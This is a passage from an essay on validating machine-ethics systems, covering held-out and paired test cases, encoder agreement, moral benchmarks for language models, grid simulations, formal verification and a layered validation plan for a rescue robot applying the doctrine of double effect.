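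Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, also think the pessimists have overstated their case. They had models write checklists of what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, and compared these with checklists by professional philosophers. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points. However, Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 85.7 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test may therefore be rewarding long lists of standard considerations.

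In a further comparison, 11 models produced more than twice as many unique considerations as the philosophers did. That may be a strength in an adviser, but it could cause trouble in an encoder, because some reasoners add up every fact in the description, relevant or not.

These results also come from tests that use text, where somebody has already put the situation into words. Zhu and Lazar mention one test that is closer to a robot's position, EgoNormia, which asks models to judge social norms from first-person video. The models it tested did far worse than people. A trolley suite with ready-made encodings leaves even less to the reasoner than any of these tests, because someone has already chosen every fact, option, cause, value and goal. A reasoner could get a perfect score on it and still fail in the corridor because its encoder never registered the cry from Mr Haas's room.

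## How could the cases be made a harder test?

The published suites don't settle whether a reasoner's verdicts come from its definitions or from the person who encoded the stories. Harder written cases could, although no written case can check a robot's hearing. Most of the available remedies are ordinary practice in software testing or psychology, and they take little effort.

### Frozen definitions and blind encoders

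One remedy is for the designers to fix and publish their definitions, values, threshold and encoding rules before someone outside the project supplies new cases. Readers could then see any later repair, like the one Pereira and Saptawijaya made when they replaced a ranking rule after one of their rock variants came out wrong.

None of the published double-effect projects worked this way, but Fränken and colleagues did something similar in their study of means and side effects. Before collecting ratings, they registered three predictions: that people would judge a harm more harshly if it was a means, if it was avoidable, and if the agent acted instead of letting it happen. Only the prediction about acting failed, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, at +0.08. The paper reports no credible effect, although its printed interval, 0.02 to 0.15, excludes zero. Without the registration,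 they could have left out the failed prediction and reported only the two that succeeded.

Freezing the definitions does little to make the test harder if the designers then encode the new cases themselves. Several other people should encode them, each working alone. These people should know the formal language and the encoding rules, but not the expected verdicts. That rules out famous cases such as the footbridge, since anyone qualified to encode them already knows the expected verdicts. The testers then run the frozen reasoner on every encoding and compare the verdicts.

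Raw agreement between encoders makes them look better than they are, because two people whose encodings came out "permissible" at random half the time would still agree on half the cases. Researchers who classify interview answers or medical scans usually correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

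A high kappa doesn't prove that the encodings are right. If a strict manual required encoders to record a collision and the resulting death as one fact, they would agree because the manual had stipulated an answer to the closeness problem. But the rule would be written down before the cases arrived, so critics could dispute it.

### Changing one thing at a time

Software engineers often have to test programs without knowing the right output. One method, metamorphic testing, checks whether the outputs relate to each other as they should. For example, a calculator that gives different answers for sin(*x*) and sin(π − *x*) is broken, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. To test a double-effect reasoner this way, the tester writes two versions of a case that differ in one detail. The verdict must stay the same if the detail is irrelevant, such as the colour of the trolley, but change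 if it is relevant, such as whether a harm is a side effect or a means. A suite needs both kinds of test, because a program that permits everything passes every test with an irrelevant change.

Berreby and colleagues made one relevant change, swapping the numbers of people on the two tracks, and their program passed. They would have learned more by taking the five workmen off the main track and leaving everything else as it was.

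Working through the printed rules by hand shows that they forbid neither the push nor the switch when nobody is on the main track. The rule about the act itself covers only the act's direct effects, and the direct effect of pushing is just that the onlooker moves. The means rules apply only if a harm leads to some benefit, and the proportion rules only if a harm outweighs some benefit, but here there is no benefit. Since the program has to choose one of the two actions, it will kill somebody. It therefore permits pushing a man in front of a train for no reason, even though it forbids pushing him to save five people.

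The oversight is understandable, because the doctrine is traditionally used to test acts that have both a good and a bad effect. It is also easy to fix, and Lindner and colleagues' definitions already avoid it by requiring a positive total. But neither the standard pair of cases nor the swapped numbers could reveal the oversight.

The same model has a smaller fault that an irrelevant change, moving the five people to another section of track, would expose. In the printed output for the switch case, the trolley is on the side track and on section 1 of the main track at the same moment. The error is harmless while the five stand on section 4. If they stood on section 1, which is also past the switch, the printed rules would not stop the trolley from hitting them as well as the lone workman. The verdict would still be "permissible", so testers should compare the predicted deaths as well as the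 verdicts.

Researchers have tried altered cases on language models. Dennis and colleagues describe *Morables*, a benchmark of 709 fables and short stories in which a model must pick the right moral. Its designers also altered the stories and answer choices to expose models' use of shortcuts. Even strong models sometimes rejected their earlier answers when the framing changed.

### Forty cases and three encoders

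A small protocol could combine these ideas:

1. The designers publish their frozen definitions and encoding rules.
2. An outside writer produces ten stories without trolleys, each in four versions, which makes 40 held-out cases.
3. Three encoders encode all 40 in random order, without seeing the expected verdicts.
4. The reasoner passes if all three encodings give the expected verdict in at least 36 cases, and if kappa is at least 0.8.

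In one story, a bull is charging at five walkers. A farmhand can open a gate that sends the bull down a lane where it will kill one hiker. In the means version there is no gate, but the farmhand can shove the hiker into the bull's path, which will stop it. The remaining versions have the gate again but reverse the numbers, and one also mentions ten people watching safely from a hill.

Suppose the reasoner uses Lindner and colleagues' definitions, with every act counted as neutral in itself. It gets the switch and the footbridge right when its designers encode them. The three encoders are all careful, but the encoding rules leave them some choices. Ines records "in the bull's path and dead" as one fact, while Jonas and Petra record two. Ines and Jonas list only the people whom the decision affects, while Petra lists everyone in the story. If they make the same choices in all ten stories, the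 verdicts are:

| Version | Expected verdict | Ines | Jonas | Petra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five saved, one dies as a side effect | Permissible | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Five saved, one dies as a means | Impermissible | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
| One saved, five die as a side effect | Impermissible | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| The same, with ten onlookers | Impermissible | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
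| Matches out of 40 | | 40 | 30 | 20 |

All three encodings give the expected verdict in only 20 cases. On average, two encoders agree on two-thirds of the verdicts. Half of the verdicts are "permits", so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.67 − 0.5)/0.5, or about 0.33. The reasoner fails on both measures. If Ines had been on the design team and encoded the cases herself, the team would have reported a perfect score.

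The designers could respond by adding encoding rules that settle both disagreements. They would then need 40 new cases.

If the 40 cases were a random sample of those the reasoner will meet, even a perfect score from all three encoders would only rule out an error rate above about 7 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But errors tend to recur across versions of the same story, so the effective sample is closer to ten, and the limit rises to about 26 percent. For a perfect score on two cases, the limit is about 78 percent. These figures are optimistic because they assume a random sample, and nobody has a list of future moral problems to sample from.

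### Cases written by a program

Writing good cases by hand is slow, and writers repeat themselves. Berreby and colleagues said in 2015 that they were working on generating new dilemmas from their model of the world, possibly with new survey data. Their model suits this because it represents a situation mostly as a list of who is standing where. But a generator has to vary the causes as well as the numbers, or it will only produce more cases of the same kind.

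Fränken and colleagues' method, *OffTheRails*, starts with two causal diagrams. In one, the action produces the harm and the harm produces the good outcome. In the other, the action produces the harm and the good outcome separately. A language model supplies the details (who the agent is, what the harm is, what else might cause it), and a program combines them into a story.

Because the diagram comes before the story, it could serve as an answer key for encoders. Testers would give the encoders only the story and see whether they recover the diagram. Nobody has used the set this way, and someone would have to check the key first. In the story of Noor's park, for example, the loss to residents is a means only because it is described as one.

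Generated stories can also differ in unintended ways. If the harms in the "means" stories were more severe, people would rate those stories as worse whether or not they cared about means. Fränken and colleagues therefore had 80 people rate how good or bad each outcome was in ten of their 50 scenarios, and found no credible difference between the two kinds of story. The effects in the main study were still weaker than they had expected. One explanation they offer is that varied, realistic stories leave readers more to fill in. A reader may assume, for instance, that if Noor doesn't renovate the park, someone else will.

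*A model for prohibition and obligation dilemmas generation in virtual environments* (2019) describes a generator built for a different purpose, to confront learners with dilemmas in simulations. Its prototype for driving scenarios produced dilemmas that nobody had described beforehand. In a preliminary evaluation using written versions, the generated situations had no good solution, unlike normal ones. This shows that the program can produce dilemmas, but anyone testing a machine's use of double effect would also need to know which of the bad options the doctrine permits.

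### Scoring against graded judgements

A trolley suite marks each verdict right or wrong, although people disagree about the cases. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, built a model that predicts what proportion of people will give each answer. It imitates an observer who sees a man throw the switch and infers what he intended.

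The model represents Hank's decision as a network of choices, effects and values, and finds the choice with the highest expected value for him. It then removes parts of the network and checks whether his choice changes. Something counts as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of parts whose removal changes his choice. In the switch case, Hank would still throw the switch if the lone workman's death were removed, so the death is a side effect. Without the five he would have no reason to throw it, so he intends to save them. In the loop case, under the model, he intends the trolley to hit the man but doesn't intend the man to die. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that the intended hit could explain why people judge the loop more harshly.

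An observer can't be sure what Hank values, so the model starts with guesses. There is a small chance that he wants people dead, and a 55 percent chance that he thinks loved ones matter more, in which case a brother counts as much as 30 strangers. Seeing him throw the switch updates these guesses by Bayes' rule. The final score combines what he probably intended with the number of lives:

permissibility = 0.8 × (intention score) + 0.2 × (lives score)

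Suppose Hank's action saves five people and kills one. If the observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that he meant to harm someone, the formula gives about 0.80. At 50 percent, it gives about 0.31.

To test the model, the researchers recruited 100 people online and used 11 versions of the switch case. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. Participants said whether throwing the switch was permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he did it in order to spare those on the main track. They also used a slider to rate which he more likely believed, that all lives count equally or that only loved ones matter. The model had five adjustable parameters, and its predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. A version with three parameters reached 0.95.

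These correlations are very high, and the model has only three parameters to fit the 39 averages in the published graphs. But Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on held-out answers. More importantly for double effect, all 11 versions have the same track layout, and saving people never depends on hitting the victim. For the loop, they checked only that the model's prediction went in the same direction as earlier survey results. The 0.97 correlation is therefore very little evidence of how well the model separates means from side effects. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are at the right overall level. A model that predicted half of every true proportion would have a correlation of 1, so testers should also report the average gap between predicted and actual proportions.

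Testers could weight a reasoner's mistakes by the proportion of people who permitted each act, even if the reasoner answers only yes or no and can't reproduce the proportions itself. The penalty for each mistake could be the majority's share minus the minority's. Forbidding Denise's act, which 89 percent of people permitted, would then carry a penalty of 0.78, and forbidding Ned's, which 56 percent permitted, a penalty of 0.12. Dennis and colleagues describe a benchmark for language models, *MoralBench*, that already bases its scores on how human populations answered.

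### Checking the reasons

Even a weighted score can reward a correct verdict reached for a bad reason. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) ran an "ethical Turing test", modelled on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Their test compares a machine's choice of action in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The machine passes if a "significant number" of answers match, though Anderson and Anderson don't say how many.

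GenEth is a program that learns a principle from cases that ethicists have already decided. It starts with a principle loose enough to prefer either action in every case, then tightens that principle until it gives the ethicists' answers. Anderson and Anderson tested the results with 28 questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered all of them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) matched the program's. A majority agreed with the program on every question.

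One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85 percent. About 60 percent of the questions came from cases that the program had learned from, and the new driving questions closely resembled old ones. For example, the program had learned about a driver "greatly exceeding the speed limit", and a new question asked about one "mildly exceeding" it. Anderson and Anderson expect that rewording the questions to bring out the relevant ethical features would improve the result. It probably would, but it would also adjust the test to suit the program.

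The test compares only actions, although GenEth can trace each choice back to a clause of its principle and to the cases behind that clause. Critics of moral Turing tests object to judging a machine by how well it imitates people. A machine can pass through deception or poor reasoning, and the human standard may be lower than the machine could meet. They would rather have designers build reasoning that others can inspect and that reliably predicts what the machine will do. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends a behavioural test as a sufficiency test, in which passing is enough to show that a machine acts morally but failing need not show that it doesn't. That may be the best anyone can do with a closed system. A double-effect reasoner is already open to inspection, so its testers need not rely on behaviour alone.

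Asking people to rate the explanations shows how readers respond to them, but a well-written explanation may have little to do with how the program reached its verdict. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 US adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's as better on almost every measure, including trustworthiness.

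Paired variants offer a better check. If a program's stated reason for forbidding an act is that the death is a means, testers can rewrite the story so that the death is only a side effect and change nothing else. If the program still forbids the act, the stated reason wasn't the whole reason. Lindner and colleagues' footbridge encoding would fail this check because it also labels pushing as bad in itself.

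### When there is no single right answer

Dennis and colleagues set out four challenges for any benchmark in machine ethics, and these remedies meet some of them better than others. One challenge is to say exactly which ability the benchmark measures. A chatbot that calls revenge porn wrong has made a moral judgement, but it makes a moral decision only when it refuses to create some. Comparing the available options is another ability. The designers of the protocol with 40 cases would have to state that it measures judgement of one proposed act at a time.

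Another challenge is to specify how people will use the machine's output. Dennis and colleagues give the example of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and could break into Carla's house to take some of hers. A machine that advises Hal won't break in itself, and what is right for a person may be wrong for a machine in the same circumstances. Freezing definitions or adding encoders doesn't address this. Each case would have to state whether the person or the machine acts, and covering both would turn 40 cases into 80.

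The remedies help more with the challenge of moral features and explanations. Dennis and colleagues want benchmarks to show which features of a situation a machine considers and how it trades them off. Existing systems differ widely in both respects. GenEth, for instance, can treat a robot's readiness for work as an ethical matter, and therefore also how often it recharges. Having people encode the cases independently would at least show where they disagree about what belongs in the description. Because the stories start out as prose, teams with incompatible formal languages could all use them.

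The remaining challenge is that many moral problems have no agreed answer. Dennis and colleagues want a benchmark to allow a range of acceptable outcomes, perhaps judging a disputed answer by the quality of the reasons for it. Allowing several outcomes is easy to do, but it makes the test easier to pass. If both verdicts count as acceptable in 15 of 40 cases, a program that flips a coin would average 27.5 correct answers, or 69 percent. Testers should therefore report results on the disputed cases separately.

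Anderson and Anderson would not let machines make decisions on which ethicists disagree. In their test, at least one ethicist disagreed with the program on 11 of the 28 questions, so requiring unanimity would leave the machine only 17 to decide.

Paired variants help most here because testers don't have to settle the right verdict first. They can accept either verdict on the loop case and still require that it stay the same when the trolley is repainted. But someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and that can be a moral question too. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' experiment, people judged it highly impermissible for Hank to kill two strangers to save one, but permissible when the one was his brother. A designer who believes all lives count equally would list that change as irrelevant, and would fail a program for agreeing with most of the participants.

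## What would it take to validate a whole agent?

A written case, even a carefully chosen one, covers one proposed act. A working robot performs thousands of acts, and each one changes the situation in which it chooses the next. It can do harm by arriving too late, or by repeating an act that would be harmless once. Several groups have built simulations in which an agent moves around, makes its own choices and is scored on what it did.

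### Trolleys on a grid

*MoralityGym* is a benchmark of 98 tasks for agents that make a sequence of decisions. A simulated robot has to reach a goal square on a grid while trolleys run along tracks and hit anyone in their way. The robot can move, wait, flip a lever next to it, or push an adjacent person, animal or robot one square away. Its reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly and unharmed. A separate score measures how well it follows a ranked list of moral rules.

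In one task the robot can let the trolley kill five people, flip a switch so that it kills three others, or push one person in front of it. Two rules apply. One forbids harming people by "personal" action, which here means a push, and the other tells the robot to keep deaths low. In the paper's worked example, the higher-ranked rule has a weight of 200 and the lower one a weight of 1. The score for each choice is then the weighted average of how well it satisfies the two rules:

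| Choice | Deaths | Score if the ban on personal harm ranks first | Score if keeping deaths low ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Under the first ranking, a robot that ignores the five people scores only 0.002 less than one that makes the best choice. Nobody could see that difference in an average over many tasks, so testers also need the score for each rule, which the designers publish.

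The designers trained several agents by reinforcement learning. On the standard switch task, with a ranking that counts only who comes to harm, an agent trained on the task reward alone scored 0.037, lower than the 0.297 scored by an agent that moved at random. An agent whose reward also included a penalty for breaking the moral rules scored 0.935.

The random agent is a useful check on the other results. In a task that offers a push, a switch and self-sacrifice, the paper contrasts the agent with the penalty, which scored 0.996, with the agent without it, which scored 0.192. But the random agent scored 0.955, higher than the 0.849 of an agent trained with a method designed to respect safety limits. An agent moving at random presumably seldom pushes anyone, and the score depends mostly on not pushing people.

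The penalty used in training also has a gap, because it applies only the first time in a run that an agent breaks a rule against an action. After the agent has pushed one person, further pushes add no penalty under that rule, although any further deaths still count under the other rule.

None of the rankings in these experiments distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. The rule against personal harm is in effect the ban on personal force. It permits using the man as a means in the loop case but forbids fatally pushing someone aside to reach a lever, whereas the means test would do the reverse. The designers accept that the switch and footbridge cases differ in more than the push, and they suggest adding rules based on counterfactuals in later versions.

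### A rescue vehicle with one moral rule

In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) put a rescue vehicle and five victims on a 20-by-20 grid. The vehicle has 45 time units to reach each victim and can carry two at once. A user assigns it one victim, but it may meet others on the way. Five four-by-four patches are hazardous, and entering one breaks the only moral rule in the simulation.

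The researchers ran five kinds of agent through the same 1,000 random scenarios. They did this once with a time penalty for entering a hazard and once without:

| Agent | Stops for other victims | Avoids hazards | Assigned rescues completed, without the time penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | 50.7% |
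| Dutiful | Only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time | Yes | 81.1% |

The three agents that avoid hazards never broke the rule. The time penalty also gave them an advantage over the amoral agent, because each hazardous square took six time units instead of one. Under the penalty, the amoral agent completed 72.6 percent of its assigned rescues, compared with 81.3 percent for the deontic agent and 81.2 percent for the dutiful one.

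Without the penalty, the amoral agent rescued every assigned victim, while the deontic agent failed to rescue almost one in five. The paper doesn't break these failures down, but most of the people left behind were probably standing in a hazard, where the rule kept the agent from going. Each hazard patch covers 4 percent of the grid, so five patches placed at random leave about 0.96⁵, or 82 percent, of the squares clear, which is almost exactly the deontic agent's completion rate. Counting only violations would give this agent a perfect score, even though it probably failed to rescue the victims in the most danger.

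The utilitarian agent's poor result is weak evidence against utilitarianism, because its formula counts outcomes only up to the moment when the vehicle picks up the extra victim. The formula gives 50 points for each victim on board and subtracts 100 for each one who has died by then. If the detour means that the assigned victim will die ten steps later, the formula leaves that death out. The dutiful agent does check whether it can still reach the assigned victim. It rescued 1.54 people per mission on average, against 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent, so looking further ahead helped save more people as well as fulfil the duty to the assigned victim.

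This simulation can't test the means condition of double effect. Victims die because the vehicle comes too late or not at all, and no victim's death helps anyone else. An agent with no concept of a means could therefore get the best possible score.

### A bridge and a care home

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a simulation that comes closer. An agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge, where people may be in its way and it can knock them into the river. Others may fall in by accident and will drown unless the agent rescues them. A "moral judge" corrects the agent's behaviour, and from these corrections the agent learns which facts are reasons for which duties and which duty takes priority.

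The agent can face a real conflict here, since it may have to push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person in time. But the person on the bridge is only an obstacle. If he vanished, the agent could cross more easily, so by Thomson's test the harm to him is a side effect. The simulation as described has no case where the agent needs someone's body to save another person.

The bridge case shows how two reasonable methods can disagree. Dargasz writes that an agent that gives rescue priority and pushes the person off the bridge is arguably reasoning soundly. But if that person is likely to drown, a double-effect reasoner that requires an action's total effect to be positive would forbid the push.

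The dilemmas that Ramanayake and Nallur published for an eldercare robot involve more familiar situations. Dennis and colleagues call them structured but informal descriptions of conflicts between values. That format leaves out whether a harm is a means or a side effect, a distinction that double effect depends on. Suppose a robot looks into a bathroom to check whether a resident has fallen. It finds out by seeing her, so her loss of privacy looks like a means. If the robot glimpses a different resident undressed as it hurries past an open door, his loss of privacy is a side effect. Both cases set privacy against safety, so testers who recorded only the values would treat them as the same.

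### What a proof adds

Simulations test only a sample of an agent's behaviour, so an agent that behaves well in 1,000 scenarios can still behave badly in the next. Formal verification can rule out violations of a precisely stated property. One form of it, model checking, examines every run that a model of the program allows and either confirms that the property always holds or finds a run in which it fails.

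Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, formally verified an agent that ranks ethical concerns and chooses between plans. They proved that it picks the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, explain how they checked one scenario, an emergency landing by an unmanned aircraft. The aircraft might be able to land in a field with power lines, in a field full of people, on an empty road or in an empty field. The verification tool tried every combination of these plans and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

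Four plans give sixteen combinations, which a person could check by hand. The same method works for thousands of combinations, and the tester doesn't have to guess which ones will cause trouble.

The proof covers what the agent tries to do given its beliefs, but not whether a belief such as "the field is empty" is true. Someone also has to tell the agent which concerns each plan violates. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a forerunner of the 2016 paper, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used planners written by hand for each scenario to supply these labels. The program then chose between plans by comparing the labels.

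The ranking can also be wrong, and the same paper contains an accidental example. An aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left and hit the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or go straight on towards an aircraft with people in it. The text numbers the concerns from 1 to 4, from damage to the aircraft itself (least serious) to a collision with the manned aircraft (most serious). The printed code reverses these numbers, which under the paper's definition would make going straight on the most ethical plan. This is presumably a printing slip, since the agent in the test turned left. But if the real program had contained the same error, it could still have been proved to always follow its ranking.

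Even when the agent ranks plans correctly, it records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. In a trolley case, it would treat two plans that both risk hitting people as equally ethical, even if one endangers one person and the other endangers five. Lindner and colleagues also point out that the system doesn't distinguish harm as a means from other harm. The proof, though sound, therefore doesn't show that the agent reasons by double effect.

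Later researchers have extended formal checks to behaviour over time. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Priya and Rao, who combined a logic of obligation with a logic of time and applied the combination to loan decisions and to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The designer of a rescue robot could use such a logic to state that the robot must eventually return to any victim it has promised to help, which a check on single acts can't express.

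### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher also report applying double effect to a smart home. Their program, Juno, which reimplements HERA, could turn on the lights and start an evacuation. They wanted it to do both if a fire broke out at night, because people need light to find their way out, but it would not do both.

The encoding gave the residents' safety a value of 10 and the lights being on a value of −1, because they use electricity. The lights let people see, so they can leave the house. The lights being on was therefore a bad effect that served as a means to a good one, so the plan failed the means condition even though its total value was clearly positive.

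Dennis and Fisher say that the team could not agree on a fix. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a further effect of the lights being on, so that the bad effect is no longer a means of getting people to safety. This would solve the problem they describe, but their simplified printed model has two others. It lists the lights being on as an intended effect with a negative value, which the rules forbid. Moving the negative value to electricity use fixes that too. However, the rules also require at least one intended effect with a positive value, and the printed model gives no positive value to either of its intended effects, "lights on" and "people leave the house". If unlisted values count as zero, the rules would still forbid evacuation after the repair, even in daylight. The full model may differ on this point.

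The program followed its definition correctly, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the encoding without noticing the consequence. They use the example to argue that approval by the people affected isn't enough. They had set out to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day or other circumstances. A property like this is a good test because nobody disputes it, and using it requires no theory of ethics or agreement about trolley problems.

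Such properties need checking again whenever the encoding changes, and some systems change it while they run. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues let Juno use different values by day and by night. One example assigns a value of −1 to residents being awake at night. If people have to be awake to leave a burning house, a double-effect reasoner using that value would refuse to evacuate them, for the same reason as before. The researchers use model checking to confirm that every context preserves the most important values. They also require contexts that can apply at the same time to agree on any value they both set.

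### When the check takes too long

Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan against double effect is co-NP-complete. This matters more for a rescue robot than in a trolley case, because the robot writes its own plans and some of them are long. A checker can show that a harm is a means by finding one set of steps for which the plan fails without the harm, but to show that the harm is not a means, it has to show that no such set exists.

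Suppose the robot drags a casualty through smoke, and each step adds another exposure. A checker that tried every combination of these exposures, at a million per second, would need about one second for 20 steps, 18 minutes for 30 and almost 13 days for 40.

These figures are for the simplest possible method. Better algorithms take shortcuts on many problems, and most harms come from one or two steps in a plan, which leaves few combinations to try. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking whether a plan is the best available by utilitarian standards is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists generally believe makes it harder than checking double effect. Checking that a plan contains no act that is bad in itself takes only one pass through its steps.

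But nobody can promise that the check will finish before the water rises, so the designers have to decide what the robot does if it runs out of time. The robot could wait for an answer and risk leaving a victim to die, or it could act without the check that was supposed to make it trustworthy.

### How other fields approve autonomous machines

Aviation regulators already certify machines that can kill people, and they use more than one kind of evidence. Fisher and Jump worked on a proof of concept that combines formal verification with flight simulation to certify unmanned aircraft. Formal verification covers the decisions of the program in charge, and the simulation shows how those decisions affect an aircraft in flight. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) also recommends combining formal and informal methods, since the uncertainty of the real world causes problems for both.

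The brake-failure scenario came from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Such conversations are a better source of cases than the philosophical literature for a machine with a particular job, because pilots know which emergencies actually happen.

A United Nations working group has proposed validating automated vehicles through simulation, tests on closed tracks and public roads, audits of the manufacturer, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. Engineers draw the test scenarios from a catalogue of traffic situations, such as another car cutting in. In most of these, the right answer is obviously to avoid the crash.

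DARPA, the US defence research agency, has approached the harder cases in two programmes. In the Moment compares algorithms with trusted human decision-makers in situations where experts disagree, such as choosing which casualties to treat first on a battlefield. ASIMOV aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. Comparing algorithms with trusted experts is similar to matching a reasoner to survey answers, except that the experts know the work. Like survey respondents, they could still share a mistake. Rating the difficulty of each situation would also be useful for sets of trolley problems.

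### Five layers for one robot

Suppose a fire service wants to send a rescue robot with a double-effect reasoner into burning and flooded buildings. If the robot perceives the scene correctly 98 percent of the time, encodes it correctly 95 percent, reaches the right verdict 99 percent and carries out its decision correctly 97 percent, and if these errors are independent, all four steps go right in about 89 percent of cases. A suite of trolley problems could at best measure how often the robot reaches the right verdict once the scene has been encoded correctly.

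The validation plan therefore needs evidence for each layer:

| Layer | Evidence it needs | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Staged searches in smoke, darkness and water, with the share of people missed in each condition | The robot misses a child under a blanket, so its reasoner treats flooding the room as harmless |
| Encoding | The robot's own descriptions of recorded scenes, compared with those of several people who watched the same recordings | It leaves out a second exit, or treats the cost of electricity as a harm |
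| Verdict | Proofs of undisputed properties, results on held-out and paired cases, and the share of plans it checks in time | It won't switch on a lamp to lead people out |
| Conduct in simulation | Thousands of random missions, with results for each kind of victim and scores for random and inactive agents | It breaks no rules but abandons everyone in a hazard |
| Incidents in use | Logs of what it sensed, encoded, decided and did, including near misses and rescues it declined | The same mistake happens again after engineers have seen it once |

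The fire service should validate the robot's perception first, because a proof about its verdicts is of little use if its beliefs are usually wrong. It should also report failures by condition, since a robot with an average success rate of 98 percent could still almost never find people in dense smoke.

For the encoding layer, the robot must also meet the gray box requirement, which means a checker can read its current goal and prohibitions. Testers can pause a simulated mission at random moments and compare the recorded goal with what the robot does next. If the recorded goal is to reach the stairs but the robot keeps turning back towards a charging point, the reasoner has been judging the wrong intention.

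Testing the verdict layer tests double effect itself. Suppose water is rising towards five people. In one version, the robot can open a gate that sends the water into a passage where it will drown one person. In the other, there is no gate, but the robot can hold back the water by wedging that person's stretcher into a doorway, where the person will drown. A robot that applies double effect faithfully should permit the first act and forbid the second. The fire service may disagree with either verdict, and it should find that out before it buys the robot. If the robot learns new values in use, it would need to repeat these tests. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could check itself against standard scenarios while it runs, and warn people if what it has learned conflicts with ordinary ethics.

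Choices like the one with the stretcher would rarely come up in random missions, so testers have to add some to the simulation. They also need to record why the robot did the right thing, because its planner may never have proposed using the stretcher. The result is evidence that the means test works only if the planner proposed that plan and the reasoner rejected it.

After the simulation, researchers can test real hardware without endangering anyone. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes experiments in which one robot plays a human while another makes the decisions. Such a test would show whether the rescue robot can stop in time on a wet floor, though a stand-in robot won't panic or grab hold of it as a person might.

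Experience in use is the most realistic evidence and also the slowest to gather. If a robot completes *n* missions without causing serious harm, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious harm is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred such missions would support a limit of 1 percent. A limit of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 missions, more than a fire service is likely to run in the robot's lifetime. Each major change to the software also makes the earlier missions weaker evidence.

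Ordinary incident reports would miss cases where the robot wrongly decides that a rescue is forbidden. There will be an investigation if it pushes someone into the water, but the records may show only that a person it failed to rescue died in the fire. The smart home also failed by refusing to act. Engineers should therefore review a sample of the rescues that the robot declined, even when nobody has complained.

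### Does this ask more of machines than of people?

Nobody requires a firefighter to prove that she will always choose the most ethical available plan, so it may seem unfair, or at least wasteful, to require that proof for a robot that does the same job.

But most of the layers do have a human counterpart. A recruit has her eyesight tested, sits exams, drills in smoke-filled buildings and works under supervision. After a serious incident, investigators ask what she saw and why she acted as she did. Only the formal proof has no human equivalent. Dennis and colleagues explain that regulators assume a pilot shares society's ethical standards because it is extremely difficult to determine a person's behaviour in advance. A program, they say, is much more transparent, so its designers can engineer it to meet a requirement and show that it does.

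The assumption about pilots is also reasonable. An adult who has never heard of double effect knows that the cost of electricity doesn't matter when a house is on fire. The designers of the smart home knew this too, but their program didn't account for it, and they found out only by running it. The scale also differs, since one firefighter's strange belief about what she may do affects her own shifts, while the same error in a program would be in every robot that runs it.

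The objection is stronger when it concerns how strict validation should be. People may die during validation in buildings that a less thoroughly tested robot could have entered. If no firefighter can go in, the alternative to an imperfect robot is no rescue at all, so requiring perfection would lead to more deaths. The fire service should compare the robot with what would happen without it. It also shouldn't fail the robot for a verdict on which experienced firefighters disagree.

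How much evidence a robot needs can also depend on what it can do. A robot that only searches and reports can still miss people or get in the way, so it needs good results for perception and conduct, but a means test has little relevance. Once it can open floodgates or move casualties by itself, it needs all five layers.
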